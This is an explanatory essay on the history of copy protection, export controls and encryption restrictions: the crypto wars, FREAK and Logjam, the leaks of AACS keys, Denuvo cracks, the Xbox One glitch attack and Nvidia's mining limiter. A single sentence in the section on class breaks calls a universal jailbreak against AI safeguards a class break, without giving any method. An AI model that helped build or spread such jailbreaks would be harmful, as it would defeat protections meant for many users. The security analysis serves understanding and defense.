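By the end of the 1990s the government had given up on key escrow, and encryption spread into ordinary products much as Baker had feared. According to Blaze, police encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps counted in the official report for 2010, and it did not keep them from the evidence in any of those six.

Blaze's explanation was that police had found other ways to read encrypted messages. Encryption protects a message on its way between two computers, but the readable text or the key is usually stored on one of those computers or on a company's server, where investigators with a court order can often get it. Encryption therefore does more to prevent mass interception than to protect a particular suspect.

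These figures contradict the worst predictions of the early 1990s, but encryption may still have hindered the police. The figures cover only wiretaps that the police installed, so they miss investigations in which the police expected encryption and didn't try a wiretap. Denning had reported a similar problem in 1994, when the FBI said that agents had not sought some court orders because new telephone technology would have defeated the wiretap. The figures show that the police coped without escrow in 2010, but they are weaker evidence about later years, because the most popular messaging apps have since encrypted conversations so that even the companies can't read them.

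### The expert reports of 1997 and 2015

After Clipper, the government proposed other systems, called key recovery. Some would have let private companies hold the keys, and some would have worked in software, which dealt with two of the complaints about Clipper. In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Bellovin, examined these plans in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997). They argued that the problems came from what the government wanted rather than from any one design.

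Companies sometimes need spare keys, for example when an employee leaves and nobody else can open a file. But they can keep those keys themselves, and they rarely need keys to past telephone calls. The government wanted access to communications as well, at short notice and without the user's knowledge. Whoever held the keys would have to answer requests from thousands of police agencies at any hour, while turning away impostors and dishonest employees. Abelson and colleagues thought that building such a system securely on a national scale was beyond the field's abilities, and that even a partial attempt would make encryption more expensive and less safe.

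The same eleven experts and four others returned to the subject in 2015, when officials were again asking for guaranteed access. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that many services had begun to delete each session key after use, so that someone who broke in later could not read old messages. Guaranteed access would weaken this protection, because someone would have to keep the keys or another way to recover them. It would also add complexity, which tends to create flaws, and would give attackers one place from which to reach many people's data. A company operating in many countries would have to decide which governments to give access to.

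The reports are persuasive about the danger of giving the government access to everyone's communications. They don't settle whether that danger outweighs the benefit of the crimes police might solve, which also depends on how often police need the access and can't get the evidence another way. Denning's side had argued that careful procedures could keep the risk small. Clipper never tested this, because too few people bought it for the store of keys to become a serious target. Clipper remains a standard example in arguments about government access to hardware, and the chipmaker Nvidia used it in 2025 to oppose remote shut-off controls in AI chips.

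## Weakened encryption for export

The government could offer easy export as a reward for adopting Clipper because it already restricted the export of other strong encryption. US law classed encryption as a munition, alongside rocket launchers and nuclear weapons. Americans could make and sell any encryption at home but needed a State Department license to send it abroad. Blaze recalls that the license requirement applied even to offering a free program for download, and that companies knew they would never get a license for encryption the government couldn't break.

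### Two versions of the same product

In 1992 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, negotiated faster export approval for products that used either of two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with keys no longer than 40 bits. Many companies then made a strong version for North America and a weak one for everyone else. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the strong version and 40-bit keys in the weak one. Many Americans used the weak version too, because they had to submit details showing they were eligible before they could download the strong one.

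Lotus found a compromise for its Notes email program in 1996. The international version used 64-bit keys but sent 24 of the bits with each message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. This left the NSA with 40 bits to find, while any other eavesdropper had to find all 64, which took about 16.8 million times as much work.

A 40-bit browser still had to work with servers that could use longer keys. SSL, the system Netscape introduced for encrypting web connections, let the two sides settle on a mode that both supported. In the 1996 version, the exchange went like this:

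1. The browser sent a list of the encryption modes it supported. An export browser listed only weak ones.
2. The server chose a mode from the list and sent its public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message to it. In export mode this key could have at most 512 bits. A server with a longer key made a temporary short one and signed it with the long one to show that it was genuine.
3. The browser made up a secret number, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it. Both sides calculated the session key from this number, and in export mode only 40 bits of the result were secret.
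4. Each side sent the other a checksum of the whole exchange, calculated with the secret number.

The 512-bit limit on public keys and the 40-bit limit on session keys are not directly comparable. An RSA public key, the usual kind, contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt. If the product is 3,233, for example, the primes are 53 and 61. Finding the primes gets harder as the product grows, but the work does not double with each extra bit, as it does for a session key, so public keys have to be much longer.

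### A made-up order, decrypted in eight days

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney sent a fictitious order to Netscape's server over an export-strength connection and posted the encrypted data online as a challenge. The session key was 128 bits long, but export mode sent 88 of those bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 secret.

Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, announced the answer on the night of August 15. He had used about 120 workstations and two parallel computers, mostly while they were otherwise idle. Over eight days they tried an average of about 850,000 keys a second, for a total of about 590 billion, a little more than half of the 1.1 trillion possible keys.

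Netscape replied that decrypting this one message had taken about $10,000 worth of computing, and that the next message would have a new key. Credit card thieves would have lost money on such an attack, but a company's messages might be worth far more than $10,000 to a competitor or a foreign government. The cost was also falling. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle machines to find another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

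### How the rule gave way

By then strong encryption was available abroad. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years for possible export violations, then dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. Printed books were exempt from the rules, so PGP's publishers printed its code in books. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program legally.

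Foreign programmers also removed the limit from American products. Netscape's later export browsers contained strong encryption but switched it on only for approved sites, mainly banks. Fortify, an Australian program, altered a user's copy of the browser to use strong encryption everywhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. American companies used such figures to argue that the rule cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone.

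Pressure also came from the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code for a cipher he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper about it. The State Department told him that this required an arms license. He sued in 1995, and in April 1996 a federal judge in California, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. Patel later ruled that requiring a license before publication was unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one.

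The appeals court withdrew its decision in Bernstein's favor that autumn so that more judges could rehear the case. In an earlier dispute, the State Department decided in 1994 that an engineer, Phil Karn, could export a cryptography textbook by Bruce Schneier but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. A judge in Washington, D.C., sided with the government in 1996.

The government relaxed its export rules in stages. At the end of 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's and let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop key recovery. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, and later that year the government dropped the key recovery condition. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had cosponsored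 a bill that would have relaxed the rules further.

The rules of January 2000 addressed the software industry's complaint by letting companies sell ordinary consumer products with keys of any length abroad after a single government review, except to a few embargoed countries. They also addressed Bernstein's complaint by letting programmers post publicly available source code if they notified the government. It's hard to tell how much each complaint influenced the government, but no final court ruling forced it to act, and the commercial argument had broader support in Congress.

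### What the rule achieved

The export rule still had a large effect while it lasted. Blaze recalls that the threat of prosecution was enough to discourage companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards, even as they came to recognize the need for it. Like makers of DVD players under the CSS license, these companies could not operate outside the law. People could get strong encryption by using PGP, but most used whatever encryption came with their software.

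This was a success for the NSA. It presumably made a good deal of foreign traffic easier to read in the 1990s, though outsiders can't tell how much intelligence that produced. The delay came at a bad time for everyone else because engineers were then designing the basic systems of the web. Blaze wrote in 2011 that people had been living with the resulting lack of security ever since.

### FREAK and Logjam

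Servers still supported the weak modes fifteen years after the rule ended. Operators had kept them so that old browsers could connect, and few had a reason to turn them off. Modern browsers no longer requested these modes, but in 2015 researchers found two ways to force connections to use them.

A team from Inria in France, Microsoft Research and IMDEA in Spain found the first, called FREAK, which became public in March. The attacker had to control part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network. When a browser requested ordinary encryption, the attacker changed the request to export mode, and the server replied with a 512-bit public key. Browsers should have rejected a key they had not requested, but a bug in several of them, including Safari, made them accept it. An attacker who had worked out the key's two primes could then read the browser's secret number and forge the checksums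 meant to expose the tampering.

Finding the primes took about seven and a half hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers created one temporary key when they started and kept using it, so an attacker could find the primes in advance. The researchers demonstrated the attack on a connection to the NSA's public website.

The Logjam attack followed in May. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by David Adrian and colleagues including Halderman, who had analyzed Sony BMG's hidden software, described it. Logjam exploited Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a secret. Each side raises a public number to a secret power, divides by a public prime and sends the remainder. If the public number is 5, the prime is 23 and the secret powers are 6 and 15, the two sides send each other 8 and 19. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power and divides by 23 again. Both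 get a remainder of 2, which is the shared secret. An eavesdropper has to work back from 8 to 6, which is easy with a prime as small as 23 and impractical with a large enough one.

Export mode limited the prime to 512 bits. The server signed the numbers it sent but not the name of the mode, so even a browser without bugs could accept an export reply as an ordinary one. Most of the attacker's work depended only on the prime, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computing on that prime, the team could break individual connections in about a minute each.

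The FREAK figures come from a scan that University of Michigan researchers ran when the attack became public, and the Logjam figures come from Adrian and colleagues.

| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Weak mode | 512-bit RSA | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman |
| What let the browser accept it | A bug in some browsers | The design of the protocol |
| Share of the million most popular sites exposed | 9.6% | 8.4% |
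| Share of sites with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |

Browser makers responded by rejecting short keys, and many operators finally turned the old modes off. Neither team reported criminals or spies using its attack, so the known damage is exposure rather than theft. The people exposed included Americans using strong, up-to-date browsers, whose encryption the export rule was never meant to weaken.

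### The dispute over AI and cryptography in December 2026

A new dispute over government control of cryptography began on December 2, 2026, when the NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. According to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), the agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use.

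Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the findings to the government, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

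The government's wider plans are known only from anonymous sources. Two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users could do, and a first look for itself at significant findings. They also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported a request to pause but was unsure whether every company had complied.

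On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping AI companies guard against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

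Anthropic now publicly forbids customers from using its Claude models to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It expects its new safeguards to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models, but admits that they may block some legitimate work, including number theory. Grubbs (2026), an academic cryptographer, quotes these terms in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* and fears that the NSA could win "the next Crypto War without firing a shot" by stifling independent research in the name of AI safety.

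Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, says that Blaze's discovery of a flaw in Clipper showed how government safeguards can create security weaknesses. That stretches the example, because the flaw let users escape wiretaps and did not expose them to eavesdroppers. Bernstein's case is a closer precedent, since it was about needing the government's permission to publish research.

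The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." American software companies made a similar argument against the export rule, and foreign products proved them largely right. The comparison is imperfect because foreign suppliers in the 1990s could build on published ciphers, whereas a foreign laboratory today would need a model that can find unpublished weaknesses.

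Supporters cite present dangers rather than the events of the 1990s. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called encryption a special case in which the government was right to decide who sees what. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed reserving some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. VandeHei, who called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking", reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work.

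The history of the export rule partly supports the case for restrictions, because it shows that restricting a few large companies can gain time. How much time is uncertain. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, while Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography. A delay helps only if defenders use it to replace weak systems, and Grubbs warns that broad restrictions would take the best models away from the engineers doing that work.

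## How one break reached everyone, and what delay was worth

Few of the people who copied DVDs with DeCSS could have broken CSS themselves. Johansen and two others did the skilled work once, and everyone else downloaded the result. In 2002 Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers built a general argument on this pattern in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs handed to friends. They presented the paper at a workshop on digital rights management, according to *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a report on the Linux news site LWN.

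### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues started from three assumptions:

1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people.

If copies travel freely, one unprotected copy of a film is enough to supply everyone. Stronger copy protection reduces the number of people who can extract the film from a disc, but not the number who can watch it once one person has succeeded. The film may also leak before anyone applies the protection.

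The engineers saw no technical obstacle to file-sharing networks becoming more efficient, so they advised companies to compete with them on convenience and low cost. Because a locked song is less useful to a buyer than a free unlocked copy, they thought a shop would probably earn more by selling songs without locks. EMI tried this five years later, and the other large record companies followed.

They applied the argument only to "widely distributed" goods, meaning those sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and so not to military, industrial or personal secrets. They thought companies were less likely than consumers to use pirated goods, because most companies try to obey the law. Even weak protection would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, they argued, but even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly.

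Copyright owners could therefore protect a film or song by taking legal action against file-sharing networks and their users instead of strengthening the copy protection. Courts had effectively closed Napster, the first popular music-sharing service, because it kept a central index of its users' files. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and copyright owners could identify and sue them. Biddle and colleagues expected people to turn to sharing within groups of friends, such as students in a dormitory. They thought popular songs would still spread because many students also belong to other groups.

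### Class breaks

A class break, once found, works on every copy of a system. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) gives the example of hotel doors. A burglar who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, but an attacker who finds a flaw in an electronic lock may be able to make a card that opens every door of that design. The attacker can also publish software that lets unskilled people do the same.

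DeCSS was a class break, because the key it contained opened every DVD. A universal jailbreak, a prompt that gets past an AI model's safeguards for a whole category of harmful requests, is also a class break. Biddle and colleagues called systems with this weakness "break once, break everywhere" and noted that suppliers tried to avoid the problem, for instance by making each player different.

Avoiding class breaks does not stop people from copying films, though. Even if every player needed its own laborious attack, one successful attacker could decrypt a film and put it online. Protecting individual players matters more when people want to use the player itself, which nobody can download.

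### One success among a thousand attempts

A small example shows why a restriction can stop nearly every attacker and still fail. Suppose 1,000 people attack it and each has a 0.5 percent chance of success. Each then has a 99.5 percent chance of failure, and the chance that all of them fail is:

0.995^1,000 = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percent

The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is therefore about 99.3 percent. To bring it below 10 percent, the designers would have to cut each attacker's chance to about one in 10,000.

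This calculation assumes independence, meaning that when one attacker fails, we learn nothing about the others' chances. But real attackers face the same product and often try the same methods. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the product has no flaw any of them could find, and a 50 percent chance that it has one, which each attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding. Each attacker's overall chance is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that anyone succeeds is only about 50 percent. Dependence can also help attackers. The people who broke CSS built on each other's posts, and each discovery made the next one easier.

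More attackers help only if there is something for them to find, so a very careful design can hold against a large crowd.

### A tree of keys on Blu-ray

A company that expects its copy protection to be broken can plan how to recover. The designers of the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), used on Blu-ray and HD DVD, planned for this. AACS encrypts films with AES, a much stronger cipher than the one on DVDs, and lets the licensing body revoke a player's keys so that they can't decrypt new discs.

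Revocation depends on a tree of keys. *Copyright and DRM* describes a simple version that a European pay-television system used. If there are eight players, each holds four keys: its own, one it shares with its neighbor, one it shares with the other players in its half of the tree, and one that all eight share. At first, a publisher can encrypt a disc's key once, with the key that all eight share.

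If someone leaks the keys in player 3, the publisher stops using all four. New discs instead carry three encrypted copies of the disc's key, none of which the leaked keys can open. Players 5 to 8 can open one copy, players 1 and 2 another, and player 4 the last with its own key.

The list stays short because doubling the number of players adds only one level to the tree. *Copyright and DRM* calculates that a pay-television operator with ten million customers could shut out one card and change all the affected keys with fewer than fifty messages.

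AACS uses a refinement called subset difference, which provides a key for each combination of the form "everyone in this group except everyone in that smaller group". One encrypted copy, for all eight players except player 3, then replaces three. A player would need too much memory to store a key for every combination it belongs to, so it stores a smaller set of device keys and calculates the others when it needs them. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, calls the calculated keys processing keys in its slides. Publishers put the encrypted copies in a header called the Media Key Block, and a revocation takes effect when new discs carry a new block.

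The full tree has 31 levels, but AACS uses the subset difference method only on the lowest 22 (Financial Cryptography, 2007). According to a reader's comment on CITP Blog's *AACS* series, this gives 512 separate branches and 253 device keys per player. Each branch has room for about 4.2 million (2^22) players.

### The leaks of 2007

AACS keys began to leak soon after discs went on sale. Muslix64, a member of the Doom9 forum, extracted keys that each opened a single disc, which was slow work. In February 2007 another member, Arnezami, extracted a processing key from an HD DVD player program. CITP Blog reported Arnezami's claim that the key could decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then in existence.

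One processing key could unlock every disc because nobody had yet revoked a player. The subset-difference method must always exclude something, so in each branch AACS excluded a slot that belonged to no player. All the players in the branch therefore used the same processing key, and every disc carried an encrypted media key that this processing key could decrypt.

The licensing body tried to shut down websites that published the key, a 128-bit number. Freedom to Tinker reported that users of the news-sharing site Digg kept posting it, and that Digg eventually took their side and posted it too. The same thing had happened with DeCSS, but the licensing body had a remedy that the DVD industry had lacked. Schneier on Security's *More AACS Cracking* (2007) pointed out that the designers had expected such cracks and the interesting question was how well the system would recover.

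The licensing body first had to find out which player had leaked. Device keys would have identified it, but millions of players could share a processing key. Financial Cryptography suggested giving each software player a different processing key, which would require a few more encrypted copies on each disc. This would not help if someone took a key from a hardware player, because most hardware players in use might share it.

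Even when the licensing body knew which keys to revoke, it was slower than its opponents. Blacklisting a key took at least several weeks, according to Freedom to Tinker, and attackers could crack another player in the meantime. They could also extract keys from several players, as the software company SlySoft had done, and hold some back. If each blacklisting took eight weeks, five keys in reserve would let attackers keep decrypting new films for another 40 weeks without cracking any more players.

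Attackers could also turn revocation against customers. A reader of CITP Blog's *AACS* posts imagined an attacker publishing the keys of every existing player. The industry would then have to either tolerate the leak or revoke the keys, which would leave all those players unable to play new films.

AACS limited the damage from each leak to the discs published before the next revocation. But a recovery system restores control only if its owner can cancel keys faster than attackers can find and release them, and on Blu-ray the attackers were faster.

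### Why pay television recovered

Revocation works better for satellite television than for discs. Metzger (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, explained that a broadcaster can cancel a key without ruining any stock, because its only "inventory" is a signal on its way to subscribers. The broadcaster also has a continuing relationship with its customers, so it can send them new cards.

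European broadcasters used this advantage against cloned cards in the 1990s by sending control messages that contained small programs for the cards to run. If a program gave different answers on a genuine card and a clone, the operator could use the difference to make the clone produce the wrong keys. Operators also learned to hide features in new cards and activate them only when they needed to recover from a break.

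Timing mattered to both pirates and operators. A pirate who sold a 99 percent correct copy after three weeks could ruin a competitor who needed three months to make a better one. Operators did best to wait until a pirate had driven out competitors and gained many customers before disabling that pirate's cards, because angry customers would be slow to trust the pirate again. But if operators waited too long, the pirate might earn enough to become a lasting problem. One cable station found its pirates' customers by offering a free T-shirt through a telephone number that legitimate viewers could not see.

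The companies also filed lawsuits, hired private detectives and gave consultancy contracts to laboratories that might otherwise have helped pirates. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer Sky's card and sold forgeries through Ireland, where they were still legal. A spy Sky placed in Cary's Dublin office copied documents showing that the business was really run from Britain. When the British authorities declined to prosecute, Sky brought its own case and won.

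Pay television companies eventually brought piracy under control, although pirates had broken card after card. This was expensive, and it depended on constant contact with the cards and on having only a small number of commercial opponents. Film studios had neither advantage against free copies on the internet.

### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One games console, released in 2013, went about twelve years without a comparable break. In 2019 Tony Chen, a security engineer at Microsoft, gave a talk on how the company had protected it better than its earlier consoles, according to Pure Xbox (2026). In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a successful attack, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference.

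When the console starts, a small program fixed in the chip checks the next piece of software before letting it run. That software checks the next piece, and so on. Gaasedelen attacked the fixed program, which contains only about 19 kilobytes of code. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* describes the steps:

1. Gaasedelen used power measurements and other indirect signals to find out what the processor was doing at each moment.
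2. A brief, precisely timed drop in voltage made the processor skip the instructions that set up its memory protection.
3. Another drop disrupted an operation that copied data, so that the processor jumped to code Gaasedelen had supplied.
4. That code ran before the console had checked any signatures, which gave Gaasedelen control of everything that loaded afterward.

Each drop worked about 1 percent of the time, so both worked in the same attempt about once in 10,000 tries. Equipment can restart a console automatically, and 10,000 attempts would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Finding the right timings had taken many more restarts, possibly millions.

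Microsoft cannot repair the fault, because the program is part of the chip. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) called the attack an impressive feat, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* says it affects only early Xbox One hardware and is impractical for widespread use. Anyone can copy the software that Gaasedelen decrypted, but to control another console, its owner has to repeat the physical attack on it.

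For Microsoft's purposes, the restriction succeeded. It was not broken until more than five years after the company released the console's successor in 2020. That record reflects more than the design, because many players preferred the rival PlayStation 4, which made a break worth less. Still, TweakTown reports that numerous attempts failed.

### What a few weeks were worth to game publishers

PC games are harder to protect because owners can alter the software. Denuvo, an Austrian company owned by the security firm Irdeto, sells publishers a system that adds checks to a game that are difficult to remove. Crackers have defeated it many times, sometimes within days and sometimes only after months.

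William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used these differences to estimate what delay was worth. The study, *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, covers 86 protected games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Steam does not publish sales, so Volckmann estimated them from user reviews and player counts.

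Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones can mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways. To address this, Volckmann chose to "exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked", as quoted by TweakTown. If luck largely determines when a crack appears, games that lost their protection early should otherwise resemble those that kept it, and a gap in sales after the crack shows how many sales were lost to it.

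The table combines estimates for early cracks from Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* with the twelve-week result from heise online's *Games*. The last column applies them to an imaginary game that would have earned $50 million if no one had cracked it.

| When the crack appears | Estimated loss of revenue | Loss on a $50 million game |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 20% | $10 million |
| After six weeks | 5% | $2.5 million |
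| After twelve weeks | Almost none | Almost none |

Six weeks of protection would save this publisher about $7.5 million before Denuvo's fee. Reports differ on the overall average loss for cracked games. Slashdot gives 19 percent, while heise online gives a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent over the first twelve weeks. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection after twelve weeks with little loss, and might gain customers who dislike it.

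This is the best evidence that a temporary restriction can pay, but it has several limits. Crackers may choose popular games first, in which case the timing is not entirely random. Reviews per sale may vary between games, and a crack could itself affect how many people write reviews. All 86 games had Denuvo, so the study measures the cost of losing the protection early, but not how many customers avoided these games because of Denuvo or what the publishers would have earned without it. The results may not apply to small games that few people would bother to crack.

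The estimates also show that most revenue did not depend on the protection, since even a game cracked in its first week kept about 80 percent of its expected revenue.

### Denuvo in 2026

In early 2026, a new technique removed much of the delay that Denuvo had been selling. Pirates used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and can control what the software above it detects. It fed false information to Denuvo's checks without removing them, much as RAMKEY had done with a copy-protection program in the 1980s. Pirated versions began to appear on the day of release, which Tom's Hardware described as the norm that spring. Irdeto promised countermeasures, according to TechSpot.

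In Volckmann's figures, losses are largest when protection is broken on release day. But this break was more demanding to use than an ordinary crack. Tom's Hardware warned that users had to disable almost every low-level security feature in Windows, which left their computers exposed to other attacks. Some people who would have installed a simple crack may have refused, so the loss could be below 20 percent. Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they can't be used to check this.

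Meanwhile, an anonymous cracker called voices38 released traditional cracks that removed the checks without changing Windows security, including five on one day in September. On September 14, Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo could not sue for copyright infringement because it does not own the games, so it sued under section 1201's ban on circumvention. The games ranged from new releases such as *Resident Evil Requiem* to the older *FIFA 20*, which had little revenue left to protect on Volckmann's estimates.

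The lawsuit soon affected people it had not named. Sobiraj (2026) reported in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* that DenuvOwO, a group that bypassed Denuvo in more than 60 games, disbanded in late September. A forum user suspected that the group's releases contained the source code for its bypass, which would make it easy for others to continue its work.

Denuvo has had less success against the cracker voices38. Reddit refused to supply information, and neither Discord nor Valve, which runs Steam, had anything that identified voices38. On November 26 Denuvo asked the court for more time, until March 15, to pursue internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange. *Denuvo versus voices38* (Sobiraj, 2026) reports that the cracks continued. The threat of a lawsuit deterred one skilled group, but because cracked games can be copied, pirates need only one cracker willing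 to carry on.

### Do restrictions always fail?

In 2002 Biddle and colleagues wrote that crackers had broken every software copy-protection system in use. People often extend this into a rule that technical restrictions always fail. The best-known cases fit that rule partly because a break leads to news stories, lawsuits and research papers, while a restriction that works gives people little to write about.

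Suppose companies build 100 restrictions and 30 fail. If journalists write about 20 of the failures and two of the successes, a reader who counts the published cases will find a failure rate of 91 percent instead of 30 percent. Volckmann's study is less prone to this bias because it began with a set of protected games instead of a list of famous breaks.

Counting known breaks can also understate how often restrictions fail, because a criminal or a spy agency may keep a break secret, as attackers did with their reserve keys for AACS. Some restrictions that seem to hold have therefore already failed. Nobody knows the true proportion that fail, and we can't work it out from the famous cases.

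How long a restriction lasts also matters. If any eventual break counts as failure, the protections on the Xbox One and *FIFA 20* both failed, but each product had been on sale for years by then. A late break matters less when the product loses value quickly. A week-old football match, for example, attracts fewer viewers than a live one. Film studios had less to gain from delay because people keep buying old films.

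Companies can also reduce copying by offering something better. Before 1983, a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, typically cost about $500, plus $50 for a book that explained it. Borland then sold its Turbo Pascal compiler for $49.95 with a good manual. Anderson borrowed a friend's copy, liked it and bought one. Cheap streaming services later gave people a similar alternative to copying music and films, as Biddle and colleagues had recommended. But streaming also moved enforcement to the company's server, so we can't tell how much of its success came from convenience alone.

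The general rule is therefore too strong, and a narrower version fits the evidence better. Someone will probably break a restriction, and others will benefit, if millions of people have the protected product, many of them want the restriction removed, and the unlocked version is easy to copy and share. The restriction may still be worth building if it holds for long enough.

### When one use is enough to do harm

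A game publisher can tolerate some piracy because its losses add up gradually. If 5 percent of customers use a crack instead of paying, the publisher keeps the other 95 percent of its sales. But if a restriction is meant to prevent a disaster that one person could cause, sales to everyone else do not make up for the disaster.

Schneier explains class breaks by comparing two kinds of insurance risk. Burglaries hit different houses over the year, while a flood hits the whole neighborhood or nobody. Class breaks are like floods, except that attackers look for them deliberately and adapt to the defenses. Schneier thinks the precautionary principle matters more when the possible harm is great enough, which would mean holding back a technology until its makers can prove it secure.

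Copying makes this problem worse because people who want to cause harm can use a method that someone else had the skill to find. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, suppose that ten want to cause serious harm and the rest are hobbyists. If every attacker has to succeed alone, the chance that at least one of the ten gets through is about 5 percent. If anyone who succeeds publishes a method that all the others can use, it rises to more than 99 percent.

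Deterrence would still help. If the threat of prosecution scared away 900 of the 1,000, the chance that anyone found a method would fall to about 39 percent. A dangerous person who got past a restriction might also still lack the money, materials or skill to do harm.

A new game earns most of its money within twelve weeks, so delaying a break in its copy protection helps the publisher even if it does nothing further. Delaying the spread of a method of attack is worth less unless the people it threatens use the time to fix the weakness or prepare for it, because the method stays dangerous until they do.

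## Limits built into processors, and proposals for AI chips

Denuvo has to protect games on computers made by other companies. Nvidia was in a stronger position when it restricted its own graphics cards, because it designed the chip, its firmware and the driver (the program that lets a computer use the card). Gamers were struggling to buy cards, partly because people also wanted them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed.

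### The mining limiter

Miners' computers guessed at a number that would pass a mathematical test, and the Ethereum network paid for successful guesses. For every guess, the card had to read 64 scattered pieces of a large table in its memory, each 128 bytes long, or 8,192 bytes in all. The RTX 3060 could read about 360 billion bytes a second, so without a limiter or any tuning its top speed was:

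360 billion ÷ 8,192 = about 44 million guesses a second

Games rarely need to read memory in such a steady, scattered way, so mining was fairly easy to recognize. Nvidia said its software detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining method, but did not publish the test. Bryan Del Rizzo, a company spokesman, said the limit depended on more than the driver, and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop anyone from removing it.

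The card went on sale on February 25. In mid-March Nvidia released a test driver for developers that switched the limiter off. The company said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people had already saved copies. Nobody had broken the handshake. The driver passed because it came from Nvidia, which is what the handshake checked.

The driver restored full speed only in some setups, which made it less useful to people running many cards in one machine. From May 2021 Nvidia sold revised cards that did not work with the leaked driver, and extended the limiter to more expensive models. That summer a mining program brought limited cards up to about 70 percent of their normal speed. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that restored full speed. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining.

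The limiter made cards less attractive to miners, who paid more for older cards without it, but there were still too few cards for gamers. The RTX 3060 had an official price of $329 but often sold for about twice that in 2021, when miners could make money even with a card running at half speed. Card prices fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value and more cards reached the shops. Card prices kept falling after NiceHash removed the limit, which suggests that the price of Ethereum mattered more than the limiter.

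Nvidia had another reason to separate the two groups of buyers. At the same time, it launched a line of processors for miners, and it sold about $550 million worth of them in its 2022 financial year. These processors had no video output, so miners could not sell them secondhand to gamers in competition with Nvidia's new cards.

### Why secure areas leak

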